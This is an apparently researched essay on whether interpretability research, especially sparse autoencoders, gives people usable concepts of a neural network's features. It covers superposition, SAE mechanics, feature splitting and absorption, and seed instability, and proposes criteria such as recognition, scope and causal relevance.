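# Whether interpretability gives people usable concepts of a model's features

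## Features, concepts and three kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what goes on inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network but do not write the rules it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines the network's internal computations. Researchers in this branch report parts of networks that respond to floppy ears, insecure computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually describe each part in a short phrase like these, which may or may not give a reader a working grasp of the part.

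### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. A language model computes one such list at each layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. An image model runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, treats a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the detector.

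A list of 512 numbers can also be treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction in this space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. A single neuron corresponds to the direction in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight. We measure how strongly an activation vector points along a direction of length one by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

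Many researchers assume that the patterns a model detects in its input correspond to directions in its activations. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation rather than a law. Adding a direction to the activations often shifts the output in the expected way, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

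### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to only one thing, especially in image models, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Nobody can tell from that neuron's activity alone which of the four was in the input.

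*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports on a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or under two percent. Some of the shortfall may be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer rather than to the neurons themselves.

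The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. In one case, the network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

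When directions overlap, a feature active along one also registers along the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction. If features are seldom active together, these false readings don't add up and so stay small, and the network can remove them by subtracting a little from every reading and setting anything negative to zero. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. But once there are more directions than neurons, some neurons must take part in several of them, and those neurons look polysemantic.

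*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls superposition one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. The caution is deserved, because nobody has established that it is the cause in large language models. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and its input contains one of four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly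 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes activations apart

If features lie along directions that share neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) that an SAE's middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, and that a constraint keeps most of its values at zero. An ordinary autoencoder instead passes its input through a narrow middle layer.

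The encoder comes first. It takes an activation vector x and computes one number for every entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list f is the sparse code, in which nearly every entry should be zero. The decoder then multiplies each dictionary direction d by its entry in the code and adds up the results:

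x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights so as to make a loss small over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on all activity in the code, and λ sets its strength.

In a simple example, a layer has three neurons, the offset b is zero, and the dictionary holds four directions, two of which are A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder turns the activation vector (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) into the code (2, 1, 0, 0), which means A has strength 2, B has strength 1 and the other two directions are off.

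| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 × B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic because its value of 2.2 combines 1.6 from A with 0.6 from B, and only the decomposition separates them. Taking the vector's dot product with each direction would not give the correct strengths. It gives 2.48 for A and 1.96 for B, because the two directions overlap. The encoder has its own weights because it has to correct for this overlap.

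The example also shows a flaw in the penalty, which can favor a slightly wrong code over the exact one. With λ at 0.5, the exact code has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 1.5. Shrinking the strengths to 1.9 and 0.9 raises the error to 0.03 but lowers the penalty to 1.4, so the total falls from 1.5 to 1.43. A popular variant, the Top-k SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

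Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features; they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Anthropic's later work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet reached about 34 million features, and its researchers thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. Training doesn't name the features, so a person, or more often a language model, looks at inputs on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. The loss doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would find the same features.

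### What researchers have called a feature

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that the word "feature" has meant in this field:

- a single neuron, as in early work on image models;
- a direction in activation space along which some property of interest varies;
- a dictionary element, meaning one of the directions an SAE has learned, which they describe as the dominant usage now;
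- a component of a circuit, where a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation.

The list is roughly chronological. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar progression, from units that matched visible patterns, to the search for better directions, to circuits whose nodes are themselves learned features. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily. They considered three definitions and worked with one in which a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large model, but they warned against settling on any definition too early.

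A second ambiguity matters more here. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Below, "feature" always means the vehicle, a unit inside a model that responds to some pattern and can affect the output. This unit is usually a direction in the model's activations.

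That definition doesn't require anyone to understand the feature. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, which is reasonable in a survey of methods but would assume the answer to the question here. Joshi and colleagues treat whether a given feature means something to people as an empirical question, which is the better starting point.

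### The feature in the model and the concept in a person

From here on, "concept" means a person's ability to tell which cases belong to a category and to reason about that category. Someone with the concept of a floppy ear can recognize one on a breed of dog they have never seen, and can say what would have to change for the ear to count as upright.

The literature uses "concept" both for what people have and for the features a model learns. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not have a natural human description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write of the "features (or concepts)" that a network learned in training. "Machine concept" is a safer term for a pattern that a model distinguishes and uses, whether or not any person has a concept of it.

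The difference shows up in how people test whether part of a model matches a concept. Ronge and colleagues adopt two conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, the part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. Both conditions concern the model, but they also assume that someone already has the concept of addition and can pick out the instances. With an SAE, the feature comes first, and someone must then work out what, if anything, it is a feature of.

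A word can obscure how far that work has got. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings. The label "floppy ear" fits all of them, so it can't tell them apart. People recognize other patterns but have no ready name for them, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions for which people have no word or image. Having a label is therefore different from having a concept, and a usable concept requires still more, including the right scope and some bearing on what the model does.

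### Causal, structural and mechanistic explanations

Explanations of features come in several kinds, and they need not teach a person the same thing.

A causal explanation gives the effects of changing the feature. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. The standard intervention is steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. In an Anthropic experiment that Ronge and colleagues recount, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The model suggested walking. When the researchers held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, the model answered "Walk across the bridge".

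Observation alone would not have shown this. Millière and Buckner compare decoding information from a model to reading ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Joshi and colleagues grade such evidence with the example of a model refusing a request. If an activation pattern correlates with refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, then the pattern has an effect under the conditions tested. People often want to know what would have happened on one particular prompt had the pattern been different, and neither result settles that.

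A structural explanation describes how features are arranged relative to one another, such as which lie close together, which point in opposite directions and which differences repeat. It doesn't involve intervening on the model. The classic example is from word vectors, where king − man + woman lands near queen, so the step from "man" to "king" roughly matches the step from "woman" to "queen". Joshi and colleagues connect this outlook with structuralism, the view in philosophy of science that knowledge concerns relations and not things in themselves, much as two coordinate systems can describe the same shape. Williams and colleagues mention philosophical theories that go further, on which a representation gets its content from a correspondence between the arrangement inside a system and an arrangement outside it.

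A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that compute a result, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces the outcome. For instance, an image model might detect a car by combining features for windows, wheels and car bodies. Every mechanistic explanation is causal, but not every causal explanation is mechanistic. The steering experiment showed that the transit feature can put a bridge into the answer, but left the steps in between unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the standard with a heated metal rod. "Metals expand when heated" is a law, while the mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart. *Mechanistic?* (2024) notes that some researchers set a stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. Much of the work in the field called mechanistic interpretability provides only causal or structural explanations.

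### When a correct explanation is not enough

Every network already has one complete explanation, which is a record, in order, of each multiplication and addition it performs on an input. This record is a formal proof that the input yields the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation, and consider it neither concise nor illuminating. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), checks it against a list of explanatory virtues and finds it accurate, precise, falsifiable and causal-mechanistic. It is a valid mechanistic explanation by the field's own definition, but it is useless to nearly everyone because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, how good an explanation is depends partly on the concepts its reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do.

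Similarly, a person could have a correct account of a single feature, including its exact direction, the weights that lead into and out of it, its nearest neighbours and a table of what steering does, and still be unable to say whether the next image or sentence will activate it. The question is whether the explanations researchers actually produce give people a concept they can apply to new inputs, or only a true account and a plausible name.

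## What makes a concept usable

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main candidates: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the abilities view, having the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Critics reply that mental representations explain these abilities, and so are the better candidate. A test of interpretability doesn't have to settle the dispute, because on either view the abilities are what an experimenter can observe.

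*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) avoids the same dispute by describing the roles that concepts play. Someone with the concept of a metro can judge fairly well whether a transport system is one. Someone with the concept of addition can also use it to solve sums they have never seen. People learn concepts to different degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

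Both roles carry over to features. A person has a usable concept of a feature to the extent that they meet five criteria:

- recognition: they can pick out new inputs that activate the feature;
- discrimination: they can tell the feature from similar features in the same model;
- scope: they apply the concept neither much more widely nor much more narrowly than the feature responds;
- causal relevance: they can predict what the feature does to the model's output;
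- use: they can combine the concept with others in reasoning, or carry out a task with it.

### Matching what the feature responds to

A test of recognition needs inputs that the person has not seen, since anyone can memorise examples. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) recounts how the psychologist Irene Pepperberg took this precaution with a parrot named Alex. She asked Alex whether two things were the same or different in colour or shape, and included objects and colours that were new to the test. For a feature, an experimenter can show someone an explanation and then ask them to pick out which of a set of new inputs activate the feature strongly. If half of them do, guessing gives a score of 50 percent. But the score should be compared with that of people who never saw the explanation, because the activating inputs may share something obvious,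 such as being in French, that anyone would notice without help.

This test is easy if the other half of the inputs are random. A person who knows only that a feature has something to do with dogs will do well on photographs of spaniels mixed with photographs of bridges. A test of discrimination replaces the bridges with images that activate similar features, such as GoogLeNet's other floppy-ear detectors. Newen and Bartels, two philosophers whose account Boge draws on, set a similar standard for ordinary concepts. They hold that a creature has the concept of one colour only if it also has the concept of a contrasting colour and concepts of at least two other contrasting properties, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

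Scope is harder to measure because a feature from a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all inputs. Suppose a feature responds to a certain kind of floppy ear and is active on 20 of 1,000 images, and three people try to pick out those 20.

| The person picks | Images picked | Correct picks | Missed | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every dog | 100 | 20 | 0 | 92% | 0.20 |
| only some spaniels | 8 | 8 | 12 | 98.8% | 0.40 |
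| nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0 |

The person who picks nothing scores higher on accuracy than the person who finds all 20. The last column avoids this problem by dividing the number of correct picks by the number of images that the person picked or the feature was active on, so the score falls when a concept is too broad or too narrow. Network dissection, a method for matching parts of image models with concepts, applies the same ratio (intersection over union) to regions within images. Freiesleben objects that the method counts an overlap of just 0.04 as a match, and that even its best examples reach only 0.30. The person who picks every dog would easily pass the 0.04 threshold.

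### Matching what the feature does

A person could correctly identify what a feature responds to and still know nothing about how it affects the model's prediction. Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept cover these separately. Coactivation concerns what a part of the model responds to, and functional role concerns its effect on the prediction. The conditions also apply to scientific models. In Newton's theory, the variable m represents mass, since the theory predicts a stronger gravitational pull when the mass is greater.

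Read literally, coactivation is a weak condition, because a neuron that is always active is active on every instance of every concept. Functional role is a stricter condition, and Freiesleben doubts that single units often meet it. In one image model, network dissection matched up to 37 units with the concept "airplane". When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, performance on the corresponding class fell by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if 37 units have the same function, the other 36 can compensate for the loss of one. Removing all 37 together would be a better test, but Freiesleben only estimates the result.

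We can test a person's concept of a feature by asking them to predict how strengthening or removing the feature will change the output, then comparing their answers with those of people who saw no explanation.

The inputs that activate a feature can be a poor guide to its effects. For example, a language model might have a feature that is active on the word "New" at the start of a place name and makes "York", "Jersey" and "Zealand" more likely to come next. Someone who has learned to recognise these uses of "New" may still wrongly expect that strengthening the feature will make the model write about novelty. Automatically written labels make this kind of mistake more likely because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, the labelling procedure takes no account of how the feature influences the model's behaviour.

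Someone who can recognise a feature but not predict its effects knows what the feature detects. That knowledge may be enough to monitor a model, but they can't rely on their concept to control it.

### Reasoning and acting with a concept

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that anyone who has a concept must be able to recombine it with others. Under this Generality Constraint, someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is hungry can also think that Ann is hungry and that Bob is tall. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) observes that philosophers have since invoked the constraint for different purposes. Not all of them accept a strong version of it. *The generality of particular thought*, for example, objects to two arguments for a strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

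A weak version of the requirement is enough for features. Boge repeats an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. This flexibility suggests that the dog has separate concepts of the individuals and of the roles they can play. Similarly, a person who has learned that one feature responds to insecure code and another to jokes should be able to say what to expect from a joke about insecure code. They should also be able to suggest that the insecure-code feature caused a wrong answer, and to say what evidence would count against that suggestion. A person who can only repeat the explanation, or match it to examples like those they have already seen, does not meet the requirement.

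In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They test for a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether this helps that agent with a task. For instance, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds.

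This definition is practical because one can check whether teaching improves the learner's results. But better results alone don't show that the learner has grasped much. According to Boge, Newen and Bartels hold that a concept requires more abstraction than merely grouping similar stimuli, as in identifying birds by their beaks. The learner can also be another AI system, and a concept that one network can teach another may still be impossible for any person to grasp.

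### Sorting without being able to say how

Someone who studies 200 inputs that activate a feature might then sort new ones almost perfectly but be unable to say what they are basing their choices on. They can still meet the criteria of recognition, discrimination and scope, none of which requires words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two ordinary ways to learn a category. People may work out a rule about one or two properties, such as spiky hair and no spots, or, as in this example, weigh many properties at once, more automatically. People can also understand something they can't name. Those with anomia can't name an object but still know what it is and what it is for.

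The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that animals' representations do little more than discriminate reliably, as a thermometer does, and that concepts also require inference. This comparison casts doubt on whether a person who can only sort inputs by whether they activate a feature has a usable concept of it. The feature itself already detects perfectly whatever activates it, and anyone with access to the model can read off its activation. A person who has only learned to do the same sorting has therefore gained rather little, unless they can also predict the feature's effects or use what they have learned.

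They may well be able to, since this doesn't seem to require language. Some birds that store food retrieve the most perishable items first, and birds that have stolen food will move their own stores if another bird saw them hiding the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites these findings as evidence that animals do far more than detect.

Words still help show which concept a person is using. Donald Davidson, who thought that a creature without language could have no concepts at all, pointed out that when a man picks an apple over a pear, his choice doesn't settle what he thought he was choosing. Asking him narrows the possibilities, though his answer can also be interpreted in more than one way. Language may also matter for combining ideas. People get worse at using a landmark together with the geometry of their surroundings to orient themselves while doing another task that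 uses language, but comparable tasks without language don't have this effect. If language does help people combine ideas, someone who has a concept but no words for it is more likely to have trouble reasoning with it than recognizing examples of it.

A person can have a usable concept without being able to put it into words, though words help. Passing the concept on does require some kind of communication, and Freiesleben counts a concept as human only if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Examples can sometimes communicate a concept, as when Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts through board positions.

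### Repeating a label without being able to apply it

A person might read that a feature stands for sycophantic praise and repeat this correctly, but be unable to tell which of two new passages will activate it. Some philosophers would still say this person has a concept of the feature. *Concepts* (Rey, 1998) describes the view that people have the concept of water by interacting with H₂O in certain ways and deferring to experts in defining it. On such views, people can even be badly mistaken about what their concept refers to. For example, someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles can still be thinking about arthritis.

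Deferring to experts lets a person talk about a feature, but it doesn't help them sort inputs. It also requires an expert who can recognise what the feature responds to. Chemists can identify water, but a feature's label may have been written by a language model, and perhaps no human can reliably recognise what the feature responds to. If so, a person who only repeats the label can't acquire the concept by deferring to someone else.

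A similar failure, which is easier to overlook, is mistaking a concept of what the label describes for a concept of the feature. A person may be able to spot sycophantic praise anywhere, while the feature labeled "sycophantic praise" responds only to compliments at the start of a reply. That person understands the label and has a usable concept of sycophantic praise, but not of the feature.

### Features that fit only where someone has checked

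Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a puzzle about learning from examples. In one version, an object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before that date is both green and grue, so these observations alone can't show whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, which would make the unexamined ones blue. A feature can raise the same puzzle. It may be active on every dog in a test set and on nothing else there, but also on some kind of image that nobody thought to include.

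In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of images, a direction that separates the basketball images from the rest could represent basketballs or the colour orange. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this ambiguity affects any method that specifies or detects concepts through sets of instances, because the same instances can fit several meanings. A unit that people associate with aeroplanes may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Boge uses the term "functional concept proxy" for something that functions as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some task outside that set.

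Testing can't rule this out completely. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that agreement between a person and a model on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on others, and that nobody can check every input. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black-and-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰.

The same goes for everyday concepts, yet few people conclude that nobody can recognise a dog. It is more reasonable to say that a person has a usable concept of a feature for the kinds of input that the tests covered, and that the question is open for other kinds. Experimenters can also choose inputs that distinguish between the likely rivals, such as the pumpkins and blue basketballs in Freiesleben's example. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic datasets, which let an experimenter control which properties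 occur together.

Some mismatches may be impossible to see. Adding noise too faint to see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. If a feature responds to noise like that, no one can pick out all the images it responds to just by looking at them.

### Who has to be able to use the concept

Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a user if the user reaches the same results as the model after translating the inputs into their own terms. Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and is a matter of degree. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. If mechanistic interpretability is meant for theorists, an explanation of a feature doesn't fail just because a layperson can't follow it.

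What a person needs also depends on what they want to do. A researcher fixing a model needs to know a feature's effects, and may not care much about borderline instances. A radiologist who hopes to learn a new sign of disease from a model has to recognise the sign in real scans, but doesn't need to steer the model. Someone whose loan application a model rejected mainly wants to know what would have changed the decision, and may need no concept of any particular feature.

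Schut and colleagues chose top chess grandmasters as learners partly because concepts unknown to people might be just within reach of players that strong. If even one grandmaster learned such a concept and could communicate about it, the concept could count as human in Freiesleben's sense, but that would not show that a club player could learn it. A claim that a feature is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies who can interpret the feature and for what task.

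### The case for success in five premises

The claim that interpretability research gives people usable concepts of a model's features rests on five premises, each of which evidence could refute.

1. The model has stable features. This is false if the features depend mostly on arbitrary choices, so that a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random start, finds a largely different set.
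2. An explanation directs people to the right feature. This is false if people who have the explanation can't tell the feature from its neighbours, or if the explanation fits another feature just as well.
3. People recognise new instances of the feature. This is false if they do no better on new inputs than people without the explanation. If they do well only on inputs that activate the feature very strongly, it holds for just part of the feature's range.
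4. Their concept tracks the feature's effects. This is false if they can't predict what strengthening or removing the feature will do, or if the feature has no effect to track.
5. They can reason and act with the concept. This is false if they do no better at a relevant task than people who see only the model's inputs and outputs.

Williams and colleagues would question how much stability to demand. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Depending on researchers' choices, a sparse autoencoder may find fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones. They compare this with the life sciences, where some researchers study organs and others study cells, and neither group has picked the wrong parts. This is a good argument against insisting on a single correct list of features, but it doesn't help if two dictionaries of the same size, made for the same purpose, differ only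 by chance. A concept that someone learned from one might then have no counterpart in the other.

The premises also have to be true of the same features and the same people. Suppose each of the five holds for 80 percent of a model's features. If they all fail on the same features, people can have usable concepts of the other 80 percent. If the failures are independent, the figure drops to about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power), and if no two premises fail on the same feature, it is zero. A good result on recognition in an image model and a good result on steering in a language model therefore don't show that people have usable concepts of either model's features.

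People who can't recognise features from short labels might still manage with pictures, examples or a period of training, so a negative result with labels alone isn't conclusive. Success at a task isn't conclusive either, since a person can amplify a feature because its label sounds right and get a better output without knowing what the feature responds to. Evidence from tasks supports the claim that people have a usable concept only if the same people can also recognise the feature and predict its effects.

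## Whether a model has stable features to form concepts of

A concept of a feature has to be of something other people can find too. Someone can learn to pick out inputs that activate a feature even if only one SAE finds it, because the feature responds to them consistently. But they have then learned about that SAE, and perhaps little about the model. They can't use the concept to check a colleague's results from another SAE, or expect it to apply after someone retrains the first.

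Researchers have tested the first premise by varying the images they run through a model, the size of the dictionary and the random numbers that training starts from. They have also replaced the trained model with one that has random weights, and so no learned features to find.

### One model, two sets of images

Methods older than SAEs have this problem too. Some explain an image classifier by running it on a probe dataset, a second set of images in which people have marked the objects and their parts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and compared the results from two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Network dissection, one of these methods, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. It labeled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one dataset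 usually scored below the method's threshold on the other, so polysemantic neurons that respond to both concepts probably don't explain most of the differences.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a method that learns a direction for a concept such as "ceiling" from images with and without ceilings. Two datasets should yield similar directions for the same concept. Across 32 concepts, the cosine similarity between the directions from Pascal and ADE20k averaged 0.078, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The directions still detected their concepts well within their own datasets. The researchers suspect that the similarity was low because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

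The neurons computed the same thing throughout this experiment, and only the explanations of them changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the model's training data, which should reduce the problem. SAEs don't need a list of marked concepts, but the units themselves depend on researchers' choices.

### Larger dictionaries split features and combine them

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrow features often replace a broad one. They call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, in a small dictionary. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. They don't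 consider this much of a problem, because both features are easy to identify and a user might prefer either the pair or a single feature.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size yields a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that none of its features divides into simpler ones. They compared SAEs for GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Reconstructions improved when a feature added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse when the information was already there, because the sum then counted it twice. The comparison showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest,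 including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Large dictionaries have a different fault. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes any coloured shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. If "blue" and "square" lie along perpendicular directions of length one, the six-feature dictionary describes a blue square with two strengths of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" direction of length one, halfway between them, needs a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are equally exact, so training favours the nine combinations, even though they contain no new information.

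To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, as if those directions were activations. It approximated each one by combining about four of 2,304 simpler directions. For a feature representing Albert Einstein, these included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The simpler directions captured only 55 percent of the variance in the original ones, so many of the original features may be more than combinations of them. Still, the result counts against the idea that a bigger dictionary gets closer to atomic features.

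### A general feature with gaps in it

Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious fault in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One of its features seems to stand for words starting with S and is active on most such tokens, but not on "short". The model can spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) can detect its first letter from the model's activations on that token. A narrower feature for "short" is active instead.

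The narrower feature carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the general feature, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant if they first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

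Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it happens for the same reason as in the blue square example. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can either activate two features or put both pieces of information into one. Training favours the second option because it activates fewer features. The general "starts with S" feature still activates on other words, but not on "short". In a toy dataset with four known features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that was active except when the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this set-up.

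They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the general feature still activates weakly. The first-letter task has since become a common test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, uses it to measure splitting and absorption.

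Absorption makes it hard to form a concept with the right scope. A person who looks at typical examples will conclude that the feature responds to words starting with S. This will be right for most new words, but the feature does not respond to "short", even though "short" clearly starts with S. To predict the feature better, they would have to memorise exceptions that arise because training favours sparse codes and that have nothing to do with spelling. Similarly, a feature for deception might not respond to a kind of deception that has its own feature.

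### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 32,768 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of them, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

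Many of the unshared features are easy to understand. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone could learn to recognise the first feature quite reliably and still have a concept that matches no feature in the second SAE.

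Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result from 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. About 52 percent of features had a match in at least 95 percent of the SAEs, and about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent. This doesn't contradict the result from Paulo and Belrose, who had also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. Their threshold is also rather generous, since it counts two directions 45 degrees apart as a match, and matched features may still differ in scope.

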